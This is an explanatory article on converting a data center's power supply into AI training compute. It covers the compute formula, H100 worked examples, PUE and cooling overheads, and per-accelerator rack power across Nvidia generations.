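# How Much AI Training a Power Supply Allows: From Site Gigawatts to Training FLOP

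## The quantities and the formula

A data center's electricity supply limits how much computation an AI developer can use in a single training run. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, in which many thousands of chips process text and other data in batches and adjust the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. This work is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and every operation uses a little electricity. Estimating the largest run a site can support therefore requires knowing only how much power the site can draw, how many chips that power can run, how fast the chips calculate, and how long they run. Most of the difficulty is in the definitions, because two people can both write "1 GW" and get estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

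### Watts, watt-hours and FLOP

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is power added up over time, measured in watt-hours. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A campus that draws a steady 1 GW for 100 days uses 2.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours). That would supply about 240,000 US households for a year if each uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours, as assumed by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computing and electricity AI models use.

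Computation is likewise measured as an amount and as a rate. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Chipmakers write the rate as FLOPS, with a capital S, so a chip with "1,000 teraFLOPS" performs 1e15 FLOP per second (1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Chips usually combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that instruction as two FLOP, as data sheets do, but some authors count it as one, which halves their totals.

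Training compute is the total FLOP a run uses, and by convention it covers only the final version of the model. Experiments and abandoned models take many times as much computation as the final run, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

AI training runs on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 is the common reference chip, though newer chips outperform it. Nvidia lists its thermal design power, roughly the most the chip draws in sustained work, as up to 700 W. Its peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format, is about 1e15 FLOP/s.

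### Why power is the limit

The total FLOP of a training run depends on how much energy it uses. An H100 in a realistic training run performs about 2e11 FLOP for each joule the site takes from the grid (a joule is one watt for one second). A campus with a tenth of the power could therefore reach the same total by running ten times as long, but a 100-day run would then take almost three years, and the developer would finish with an outdated design. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely for this reason, since labs want to adopt better algorithms as they appear. Because duration is limited, the total depends on how fast the site can draw energy, which is its power.

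Buying the energy is the easier part. A 1 GW campus running at full power all year would use 8.8 TWh, about 0.2% of the 4,178 TWh that the US generated in 2023. At $0.16 per kilowatt-hour, the average US household rate, 100 days of 1 GW would cost about $380 million, and a buyer of that size would probably pay less. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database puts the capital cost of a campus at typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The electricity for a 100-day run would cost a little over 1% of that.

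A bigger connection is much harder to get. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centers but can't deliver it to them quickly. Grid operators test each new connection against peak demand, which occurs only a few hours a year, and require upgrades wherever equipment would overload. Much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. On ERCOT, the main Texas grid, 42% of capacity went unused half the time in 2024. When xAI's Memphis data center came online that year, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site rather than wait for a larger connection.

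*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University analysis (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the existing US system could take on 76 GW of new constant load, about 10% of national peak demand, if the new customers cut back by 0.25% of their maximum annual use, equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown a year. The analysis leaves out transmission constraints, so the real figure is probably lower. Still, it suggests that the system already has enough spare capacity for many gigawatt campuses in all but a few hours of the year.

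Utility contracts work the same way. AEP Ohio sells data centers a contract capacity in kilowatts, and its *Data Center Tariff* sets a minimum monthly charge for large customers, however little they use. For a 1 GW contract, the tariff's formula gives a minimum billing demand of 850 MW. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), published by OCC, the state's consumer advocate. Unused capacity also doesn't carry over, so a 1 GW campus that draws only 500 MW in March cannot draw 1.5 GW in April to catch up.

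Grids can also run short of energy, even with ample generating capacity. ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy* describes the winter of 2017/18, when the region had more than 32,000 MW of capacity against a forecast peak of 21,197 MW. A two-week cold snap forced some generators to go offline or reduce output, and the region nearly ran out of energy. For a data center, such a shortage might mean some days of reduced draw, whereas a connection that is too small can limit its power for years.

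### The formula

Training compute = (site power ÷ all-in power per accelerator) × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilization × duration in seconds × share of the campus used

Site power is the maximum the campus can draw, including power for cooling and losses in converting electricity. All-in power per accelerator is a chip's own power plus its share of everything else on site, so dividing site power by it gives the number of chips. Multiplying by peak FLOP/s per chip, which the data sheet lists for a stated number format, gives the combined peak speed. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that goes to useful work, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying by duration gives total FLOP. The last factor excludes chips that are busy with other work. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that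 a facility can run many workloads in parallel or divide its capacity among several users.

Dividing site power by all-in power per chip gives the number of chips, and the rest of the formula is the standard way to estimate training compute from hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database of AI models use the example of iGPT-L, a 2020 model whose developer reported about 2,500 V100-days of training (one V100-day is one V100, an older Nvidia chip, running for a day). The V100 peaks at 125e12 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. Epoch assumed 30% utilization, so the estimate is 2,500 × 125e12 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.1e21 FLOP.

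Because the factors only multiply and divide, a 10% error in any of them, such as utilization or the number of days, changes the result by about 10%. Some factors are much better known than others. Data sheets list the peak speed, but developers seldom publish utilization.

### One gigawatt of H100s

This example assumes a campus with a 1 GW grid connection that contains only H100s and is used entirely for one training run. The size is realistic. Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. Using only H100s is a simplification, since a campus that opened now would have newer accelerators that do more computation per watt.

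For the all-in power, 1,700 W per H100 is a reasonable round number. It is an Epoch AI estimate that adds servers, networking and cooling to the chip's own 700 W. The steps are then:

- 1e9 W ÷ 1,700 W ≈ 590,000 accelerators
- 590,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 5.9e20 FLOP/s at peak, in BF16
- 5.9e20 × 0.35 utilization ≈ 2.1e20 FLOP/s of useful work
- 2.1e20 × 8.64e6 seconds (100 days) ≈ 1.8e27 FLOP

The 35% sits toward the low end of the 30–50% that Epoch gives as typical for large distributed runs.

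Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train. The 1 GW campus would do roughly 90 times as much in its 100 days, and could repeat a run of GPT-4's size in a little over a day. That ratio is rough because the GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time. Epoch classes the figure as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of 31 either way. Epoch lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. The campus would do 18 times that amount in its 100 days.

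### Where published conversions differ

Estimates of how many chips a gigawatt can power, and how many FLOP it can provide, differ. Much of the difference comes from three choices that authors often leave unstated.

A gigawatt figure can mean site power or IT power, the part that reaches servers, network equipment and storage. Epoch's ranking of campuses uses IT power, which Epoch multiplies by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, to get the facility's total. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is thus about 1.24 GW of site power. Abilene, the Texas campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, is listed at 824 MW, while Works in Progress expects it to draw 1.2 GW at peak. Multiplying 824 MW by 1.4 gives about 1.15 GW, so the two figures may well describe much the same campus. Mixing the two definitions gives the wrong number of chips. For example, dividing 1 GW of IT power by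 1,700 W, a per-chip figure that includes cooling, undercounts the chips by about a sixth.

A site's power figure may be a rated maximum or an average. Epoch AI finds that average consumption at the sites it tracks is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If a 1 GW campus averages 700 MW over a year, dividing that average by a chip's rated power undercounts the chips by nearly a third. It also counts some lost time twice, because utilization and duration already account for it.

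The per-chip figures have the same problem. Epoch AI describes its 1,700 W as peak demand, but derived it from Nvidia's "expected average power" for a cluster of 1,016 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for a separate database, which covers GPU clusters, start from the maximum rating of a single server and arrive at about 1,450 W for an H100 in 2023. The figure based on average power is higher than the one based on maximum power, presumably because the cluster includes switches and other equipment that the single server lacks. The higher figure also assumes more overhead for cooling. Using 1,450 W instead of 1,700 W raises the estimate for a 1 GW campus by about 100,000 chips.

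Number format makes the biggest difference. An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (BF16) and 2e15 with 8-bit numbers (FP8), so the same campus doubles its FLOP when a run switches from 16-bit to 8-bit. Epoch's model database counts 8-bit and 16-bit FLOP equally, but its data-center figures are all in 8-bit terms because, according to Epoch, most frontier training now uses that format. Nvidia's H100 specifications list 1,979 teraFLOPS for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, but each number has an asterisk that means "with sparsity", as the University of Tübingen explains in the documentation for its computing cluster. In that mode the chip skips zeros, and ordinary training gets half the listed speed. A reader who misses the asterisk will take 1,979 for the ordinary 16-bit speed, but it is the ordinary 8-bit speed.

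These choices can pile up. Each row below describes 1 GW of H100s running for 100 days at 35% of peak.

| What "1 GW" means | Power per chip | Format | Chips | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site power | 1,700 W | BF16 | 590,000 | 1.8e27 FLOP |
| IT power | 1,420 W (1,700 W without cooling and conversion losses) | BF16 | 710,000 | 2.1e27 FLOP |
| Site power | 1,450 W | BF16 | 690,000 | 2.1e27 FLOP |
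| Site power | 1,700 W | FP8 | 590,000 | 3.6e27 FLOP |
| IT power | 1,270 W (1,450 W without cooling and conversion losses) | FP8 | 785,000 | 4.7e27 FLOP |

The FP8 rows assume that the chips still reach 35% of peak when the peak doubles, which is optimistic if memory or the network was already limiting them. Even so, the first and last rows are both defensible readings of the same sentence about a gigawatt of H100s, and they differ by more than a factor of 2.5.

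## Cooling and power-conversion losses between the grid and the computers

In the 1 GW example, roughly 280 W of the 1,700 W of site power behind each H100 goes to cooling and to losses as electricity travels from the grid to the servers. This overhead equals 4% of the power the computers use at one of Google's campuses, and averages 52% in the main industry survey. A 1 GW connection would support about 960 MW of computers at the first rate and about 660 MW at the second.

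### From the substation to the rack

Electricity arrives at a large campus at high voltage, and transformers step it down on the way to the buildings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at this stage at 2–3% of the energy the campus takes in. The power then enters an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters and batteries that keeps the servers running when the grid fails. An "online" UPS always runs all the power through its converters, which lose 2–4% of it. Together the two stages add 4–7% to the energy the computers use, not counting cooling.

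Engineers make different assumptions about UPS efficiency. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated cooling systems in 57 cities and assumed a UPS efficiency of 99%. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulated a single data hall in Tampa, Florida, and assumed 94%. On a 1 GW site, that difference amounts to about 50 MW.

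The batteries only need to last until the generators start. *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, a template by the power-equipment maker Schneider Electric for a facility with up to 3.8 MW of IT load, has five minutes of battery power and backup diesel generators. Three parallel sets of transformers and UPS units feed the computers, and any two can carry the full load.

After the UPS, power supplies in the rack lose another 4–6% and voltage regulators beside the chips lose 8–12%, but both losses count as IT equipment consumption in data-center accounting.

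### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. Air cooling is enough for conventional racks, which draw 7–10 kW according to Ko and colleagues. A rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI hardware, draws 190–230 kW, and air can't carry that much heat out of so small a space.

Liquid-cooling methods differ mainly in how close the liquid comes to the chip. The least invasive method pipes chilled water to air coolers in the room and leaves the servers unchanged. Another puts a heat exchanger in the rear door of each rack. Direct-to-chip cooling runs liquid through a metal cold plate pressed against each processor. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Direct-to-chip has become the standard for AI racks, partly because immersion is expensive and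 hard to fit into existing halls.

In a direct-to-chip hall, a closed loop of coolant picks up heat at the cold plates and carries it to a heat exchanger in a coolant distribution unit. There the heat passes into a second loop, the facility water, which flows out to the cooling plant. In the new-build room of Schneider Electric's design, coolant enters the racks at 40°C and leaves at 50°C, and facility water enters the distribution unit at 31°C and leaves at 40°C. The room still needs fans and colder water, at 21°C, because its networking racks, which account for 640 kW of its 1,808 kW, are air-cooled.

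Three kinds of machine can get rid of the heat at the end:

- A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes. It uses little power but can't cool the water below the temperature of the air.
- A cooling tower evaporates water, which lets it go lower, especially in dry climates.
- A chiller is a refrigerator with a compressor. It can make water as cold as the operator likes in any weather, and it uses far more electricity.

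Ko and colleagues simulated cooling for a hall with 2,143 kW of servers over several midsummer days, with the servers at 75–100% load. The chiller and tower that supplied 12°C water drew 260–386 kW, or up to 18% of the servers' power. A dry cooler supplying 45°C water drew 9–17 kW, or less than 1%. Both figures leave out cooling for the small share of heat that escapes into the room's air.

### Average PUE and peak PUE

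The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a facility uses divided by the energy that reaches its IT equipment over the same period, normally a year. The lowest possible PUE is 1. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility uses 0.2 kWh on everything else for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

Peak PUE is the most power a facility can draw divided by the most its IT equipment can draw. The formula for training compute needs peak PUE because a grid connection limits power at every moment, not just on average. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the US electricity industry's research institute, likewise defines a data center's power demand as its peak demand, including cooling.

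Cooling power peaks on hot days, because chillers work harder as the outside air warms and the power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists measured PUE for each campus by quarter. The campus in Storey County, Nevada, averaged 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, for an annual figure of 1.14. A plan based on the annual figure would put 877 MW of computers on a 1 GW connection, but at the third-quarter figure the connection supports only 820 MW. It would support even less on the hottest afternoon, since 1.22 is an average over three months of days and nights. Mild climates and good designs reduce the seasonal swing. Google's Lancaster campus in Ohio reported 1.04 in every quarter of 2025.

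Designers also have to reserve power for the worst case. Schneider Electric estimates an annual PUE of 1.21–1.23 for its design in Dallas, but the design reserves a 1,500 kW supply for the chillers, plus a duplicate, to serve at most 3,818 kW of IT load. Schneider lists peak facility power as 6,250 kW in one place and 6,500 kW in another, about 1.6 to 1.7 times the maximum IT load. The higher figure equals the working capacity of the power equipment (5,000 kW for the computer rooms and 1,500 kW for the chillers), so it probably includes margin that the site would never draw. The true peak PUE would lie between the annual figure and 1.7.

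An operator could install more computers than the peak PUE allows and slow them down on the hottest afternoons. Suppose a campus has a PUE of 1.2 for 100 hot hours a year and 1.1 the rest of the time. If it installed enough computers to use its full power supply at 1.1, it would have to cut their power by about 8% during the hot hours. Even if all 100 hours fell within a single 100-day run, the run would lose only about 0.35% of its computation. The campus must still stay within its power limit at the peak, but it can get close to the computation that its ordinary PUE implies. Published estimates of chip counts generally don't assume that operators slow their computers this way.

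### Cooling without chillers

Chillers are the largest source of overhead on hot days, so a campus that can do without them has lower peak and average overhead. Whether it can depends on the temperature of its cooling water. Outside air at 35°C can cool 45°C water but not 20°C water. In Ko and colleagues' model, a dry cooler could keep the water at 45°C through Tampa's summer, but not at 32°C.

Vera Rubin accepts water at 45°C. In Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, the company states that in many climates outside air can do most of the cooling at that temperature, so that chillers "run less". That is a weaker claim than needing no chillers at all, and the weaker claim looks right. Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the water entering the racks must be for a site to go without chillers for at least 99.5% of the hours in a typical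 year:

| Cooling equipment | Water temperature | Where it is warm enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry coolers | 40°C | 71.0% of the world's land area |
| Dry coolers | 45°C | 77.2% of land area |
| Dry coolers | 49°C | All 19 climate zones |
| Cooling towers | 33°C | All 19 climate zones |

The threshold for all zones was high enough in 56 of the 57 cities, and Abu Dhabi needed one degree more with either type of equipment. So with dry coolers, 45°C water is warm enough to avoid refrigeration in most of the world, but the hottest places need water a few degrees warmer. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) similarly concluded that liquid above 45°C would allow cooling without refrigeration in every European country.

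The 99.5% standard is better for estimating annual energy than peak power. The remaining 0.5% is the hottest 44 hours of the year. A campus that meets the standard might still install chillers for those hours, and would then have to reserve power for the chillers all year. A typical weather year also leaves out rare heat waves.

Towers solve the problem but consume water. Since 33°C or 34°C is enough in every city Zhang and colleagues tested, Vera Rubin's 45°C leaves more than ten degrees to spare, and a campus that evaporates water should need chillers almost nowhere. Full-time evaporation uses between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, depending on climate and water temperature, or roughly 8 to 57 million liters a day for a campus with 909 MW of computers. Most of this use can be avoided by spraying water only while the air is above 30°C, which cut median use in the simulations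 from 1.21 to 0.03 liters per kilowatt-hour.

Warmer water also makes chips run hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power for the same work. With cooling towers, total energy use was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, though PUE kept falling as the water got warmer. Those results are based on measurements of current GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether Vera Rubin's power draw stays constant at 45°C. Extra power use in the racks may therefore offset some of the cooling savings.

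### What the published PUE figures measure

Google's fleet-wide PUE was 1.09 for 2025, with quarterly values from 1.08 to 1.11. Google measures continuously and counts all overhead at its large sites once they reach stable operation. Newer sites can have a higher PUE. In the first quarter of 2026, London was at 1.26 and Mesa, Arizona, was at 1.22, though neither had a full year of data.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, asks operators for their annual PUE. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 from 644 responses. Each site counts equally, whether it is a company's server room or a huge campus, and 27% of respondents work in buildings more than 15 years old. Weighting the sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of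 larger data centers* (2026), and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or less. Epoch AI cites an Uptime average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. Larger sites tend to have a lower PUE, but *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that a third of those above 20 MW had a PUE of 1.5 or higher.

Nvidia gives "around 1.25" for its Blackwell systems, the generation before Vera Rubin, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. It attributes the improvement to eliminating air cooling, which handles about 20% of a Blackwell system's capacity. Nvidia doesn't name any sites or specify whether these figures are averages or peaks.

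Epoch AI's multipliers, 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other operators, are peak values. Epoch based them on averages, including Uptime's 1.44, Google's 1.09 and an estimate of 1.35 for a typical rented facility, and expects the peak to be slightly above the average. The gap between the two groups makes sense because companies that control both the servers and the building can design them together, whereas a landlord has to provide cooling for whatever its tenants install. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 analysis that Amazon's cloud division funded and the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey posted, makes this point.

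| Figure | PUE | What it is | IT power from 1 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google fleet, 2025 | 1.09 | Measured annual average | 917 MW |
| Google, Storey County, third quarter of 2025 | 1.22 | Measured quarterly average | 820 MW |
| Donnellan and colleagues, all sites | 1.52 | Reported annual average per site | 658 MW |
| Uptime Institute, weighted by capacity | 1.36 | Reported annual average | 735 MW |
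| Uptime, sites of 30 MW or more | 1.44 | Reported average, cited by Epoch AI | 694 MW |
| Nvidia, Blackwell | 1.25 | Vendor's figure, basis not stated | 800 MW |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin | 1.1 | Vendor's figure, basis not stated | 909 MW |
| Epoch AI, hyperscalers | 1.2 | Assumed peak | 833 MW |
| Epoch AI, other operators | 1.4 | Assumed peak | 714 MW |

The last column treats each number as if it were a peak, which only Epoch's are.

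Few measurements exist from halls that use only liquid cooling, and Google's campus figures for 2025 and 2026 don't separate those halls from the rest, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and design estimates. Zhang and colleagues get 1.07–1.08 for current liquid cooling that never needs chillers, but with a very efficient UPS and apparently no heat left for air cooling to remove. Ko and colleagues get 1.25 for warm-water cooling in Tampa, where 20% of the heat still escapes into the room and needs a small separate chiller. Results also vary with climate. Schneider Electric estimates 1.16–1.18 for a design in San Francisco, and its *EcoStruxure Reference Design 99*, a sister design with essentially the same equipment, gives 1.15–1.16 in Paris and 1.25–1.26 in Singapore.

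A peak of 1.2 therefore looks somewhat optimistic for a Blackwell campus outside cool climates. A peak of 1.1 for Vera Rubin is plausible if the campus has no chillers, or runs them so rarely that it can slow its computers at those times.

### Why PUE can mislead about liquid cooling

Server fans sit inside the servers, so their electricity counts as IT power in PUE, the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Liquid cooling removes most of the fans, which reduces both total and IT power.

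A hypothetical air-cooled hall uses 100 MW for IT, including 15 MW for server fans, and another 20 MW for overhead, so its PUE is 1.20. After a switch to liquid cooling, the fans use 2 MW and the overhead falls to 18 MW. The hall now draws 105 MW instead of 120 MW for the same computation, a saving of 12.5%, but its PUE has risen to 1.21.

In Ko and colleagues' simulation, switching from air cooling to warm water cut PUE by 13%, from 1.43 to 1.25, and total energy use by 37.9%. PUE didn't capture most of the saving because removing the fans also cut the servers' own energy use by about 29%. That is a large share for fans, so real savings are probably smaller.

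Total-power usage effectiveness (TUE) fixes this by dividing the facility's total power by the power that reaches the computing components: processors, memory and accelerators. *How Can Datacenters Join the Smart Grid to Address the Climate Crisis?* (2021) credits the measure to Patterson and colleagues and writes it as a product:

TUE = ITUE × PUE

ITUE (IT-power usage effectiveness) is the power entering the IT equipment divided by the power reaching the computing components. Multiplying ITUE by PUE gives TUE (total-power usage effectiveness). In the made-up hall, TUE falls from 1.41 to 1.24, which matches the saving. In the Tampa simulation, it falls from about 2.0 to 1.25, counting only fan losses inside the servers. A full TUE would also include losses in rack power supplies and voltage regulators. It is harder to obtain than PUE because it requires measurements inside the servers, while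 nearly every operator already has the data for PUE.

Estimates of training compute mainly need a PUE and a server power draw that assume the same type of cooling. Combining the PUE of a liquid-cooled hall with the draw of an air-cooled server counts power for fans that the hall doesn't have.

### The 1 GW campus after overhead

The table below applies three peak PUE values, along with the theoretical minimum of 1, to the campus with a 1 GW grid connection. It uses the earlier assumptions of 1,420 W of IT power per H100, 1e15 FLOP/s in BF16, 35% utilization and a 100-day run.

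| Peak PUE | IT power | H100s | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 714 MW | 503,000 | 1.5e27 FLOP |
| 1.2 | 833 MW | 587,000 | 1.8e27 FLOP |
| 1.1 | 909 MW | 640,000 | 1.9e27 FLOP |
| 1.0 | 1,000 MW | 704,000 | 2.1e27 FLOP |

Lowering PUE from the worst of these cases to 1.1, the best realistic one, allows a 27% larger training run. Eliminating all remaining overhead would add at most 20% at a campus with a PUE of 1.2, and at most 10% at one with a PUE of 1.1. Zhang and colleagues estimate that next-generation cold plates could lower PUE to 1.03–1.04 at sites that never need chillers. That would leave 960–970 MW of each gigawatt for the computers, 6–7% more than at 1.1.

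## Power per accelerator, from the chip's rating to the rack

A 1 GW campus with a peak PUE of 1.2 has 833 MW for its computers. The number of accelerators it can run depends on the power each one needs, including its share of the processors, memory, network cards, fans, switches and power supplies around it. An H100 is rated at 700 W but needs 1,275 W with its share of the server. A Rubin GPU, the accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, needs 2.6 to 3.2 kW, depending on the power setting.

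### What a power rating means

EPRI defines a chip's thermal design power (TDP) as the heat that its cooling system must be able to manage. Because the chip's electricity becomes heat, TDP is also close to the chip's highest sustained power draw, though it may briefly draw more. Manufacturers also publish a TDP for whole racks. Nvidia describes it as a level for planning power and cooling, and warns that it doesn't predict what a workload will draw.

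Short peaks can go well above the rating. Lenovo Press' product guide *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* lists a TDP of 135 kW and a peak of up to 155 kW for a rack with 72 GB300 GPUs, the later version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A campus doesn't need to reserve 155 kW for every rack, because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads and racks don't all peak at the same moment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned the power for a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs, the earlier version of Blackwell. Different racks peaked milliseconds apart even when they worked on the same training job. A panel that feeds several racks can run 10% over its limit for 17 minutes, but trips within a minute at 40% over.

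### The parts of a rack

Meta's engineers also published a component-by-component power budget for a rack of 36 GB200 GPUs, apart from a few confidential entries. They limited each GPU to 960 W, below its 1,200 W maximum, to fit more GPUs on the site. Dividing the rack's figures by 36 gives:

| Component | Power per GPU |
| --- | --- |
| GPU and its memory | 960 W |
| Switches that link the GPUs to each other | 261 W |
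| CPU and its memory | 100 W |
| Losses in the rack's power supplies | 62 W |
| Storage drives and small parts | 22 W |
| Fans | 8 W |
| Everything else, including network cards and optical modules | 142 W |
| Total | 1,555 W |

The "everything else" row is the remainder after subtracting the published entries from the total.

These figures already assume that some parts run below their maximum, such as 90% for the switches and 60% for the drives. If every component drew its maximum at once, the rack would take 72.1 kW, or 2,003 W per GPU. Meta took roughly another 10% off the lower total, since the components are unlikely to peak together, and reserved 49.2 kW per rack, or 1,367 W per GPU. A reported "rack power" could mean any of these three totals.

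Meta's rack differs from Nvidia's standard design, the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in one rack and one CPU for every two GPUs. Meta spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks and gives each GPU its own CPU, which lets it attach twice as much network capacity. Meta also uses more switch chips for the scale-up network, the fast links among accelerators in one rack-sized group. Nvidia has nine switch trays for 72 GPUs, and Meta has nine for 36. With the same two chips per tray and the same power per chip as Meta's, Nvidia's switches would take about 130 W per GPU. Nvidia hasn't published a figure, so *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) assumes 1.7 kW per tray, or about 210 W per GPU.

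Meta's building also has no chilled water, so each GPU rack has two more racks beside it that blow the coolant's heat into the room. They add about 1.6 kW per GPU rack, or 44 W per GPU, which the table doesn't include. Liquid cooling removed most of the fans from the servers, but in this building some of the fan power moved to the cooling racks.

### From 700 W to 1,700 W for an H100

Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. That is 1,275 W per GPU, or 1.82 times the chip's 700 W rating. The chips account for 5.6 kW, and the rest of the server uses 4.6 kW, or 575 W per GPU.

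The 1,450 W per H100 in Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters comes from multiplying 1,275 W by a PUE of 1.14, an estimated average for AI data centers in 2023.

The 1.82 covers only the server. A training cluster also needs storage, management machines and a network between the servers. Nvidia's planning guide lists all of these for a cluster of 127 servers with 1,016 GPUs. The servers take 1,295 kW and the rest adds 116 kW on average, for a total of about 1.41 MW. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, turns that total into an all-in figure:

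- 1.4 MW ÷ 1,016 GPUs ≈ 1,380 W of IT power per GPU
- 1,380 W ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.97, which Epoch gives as 1.96
- 700 W × 1.96 × 1.2 for cooling and power conversion ≈ 1,650 W, which Epoch rounds up to 1,700 W

Rounding up makes little difference. Nvidia's expected peak for the same cluster is 1.44 MW, or 1,703 W per GPU with the same factor of 1.2. The average and the peak are close because Nvidia counts the servers at the full 10.2 kW in both cases, reasoning that they run at or near peak continuously during AI work.

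Other evidence supports a similar figure. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that Meta could have fitted 108,000 H100s into the 150 MW budget of its GB200 site, or 1,389 W each. That budget appears to cover IT equipment only, and Nvidia's cluster also comes to 1,389 W of IT power per GPU. EPRI estimates that large clusters need around 1,500 W per H100, which matches the power per GPU at xAI's Memphis data center, where 150 MW supplies 100,000 H100s.

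### Why the multiplier is lower for rack-scale systems

For the GB200 NVL72, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's TDP by 1.74 to get IT power, including the cluster network. The comparable factor for the H100 is 1.96. The GB200 factor agrees with Nvidia's reference design in *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which gives a TDP of 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks with their networking and management equipment. That is 2,083 W for each of the unit's 576 GPUs, or 1.74 times the 1,200 W rating.

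The factor covers equipment both inside and outside the racks. If a rack draws 132 kW, as the server maker HPE lists, that is 1,833 W per GPU, or 1.53 times the GPU's rating. Epoch then adds 14% for equipment outside the racks.

Liquid cooling explains some of the drop in the ratio from 1.82 to 1.53, since an air-cooled server needs powerful fans. But the bigger reason is that the chip's rating rose from 700 W to 1,200 W. At 132 kW, a GB200 rack uses 633 W per GPU beyond the chip's rating, which is more than the 575 W in an H100 server. Some of the extra power is also more useful for training, because the switches in a GB200 rack connect 72 GPUs directly, compared with eight in an H100 server.

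A multiplier from one generation therefore shouldn't be applied to another. Using the H100's multiplier of 1.82 for a GB200 would give 2,184 W per GPU, 19% more than the rack draws per GPU by HPE's figure.

Epoch AI has also multiplied chip TDP by 2.5 to get the power of the whole facility, in estimating that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW. That factor came from a data center with GB200 NVL72 racks as well. Dividing 2.5 by 1.74 gives an implied PUE of about 1.44, slightly above the peak of 1.4 that Epoch assumes for operators other than hyperscalers. At a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, the factor would be about 2.1, and a GB200 GPU would need 2,500 W from the grid connection instead of 3,000 W.

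### Rack power by generation

The table below uses manufacturers' ratings where they exist. The last column is the rack's power per accelerator divided by the chip's TDP, so it excludes cooling and the network between racks.

| System | Chip TDP | Rack power | Accelerators per rack | Rack power per accelerator | Ratio to chip TDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 (four DGX servers) | 700 W | 40.8 kW | 32 | 1,275 W | 1.82 |
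| GB200 NVL72, low rating | 1,200 W | 120 kW | 72 | 1,667 W | 1.39 |
| GB200 NVL72, high rating | 1,200 W | 132 kW | 72 | 1,833 W | 1.53 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 W | 135 kW | 72 | 1,875 W | 1.34 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower setting | About 1,800 W | About 190 kW | 72 | 2,640 W | 1.47 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher setting | About 2,300 W | 227–230 kW | 72 | 3,150–3,190 W | 1.37–1.39 |

The GB200 has two rows because published ratings differ. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* uses 120 kW, which it attributes to Nvidia. HPE lists 132 kW, of which liquid cooling removes 115 kW and air removes 17 kW. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* data sheet gives an operating range of 125–135 kW.

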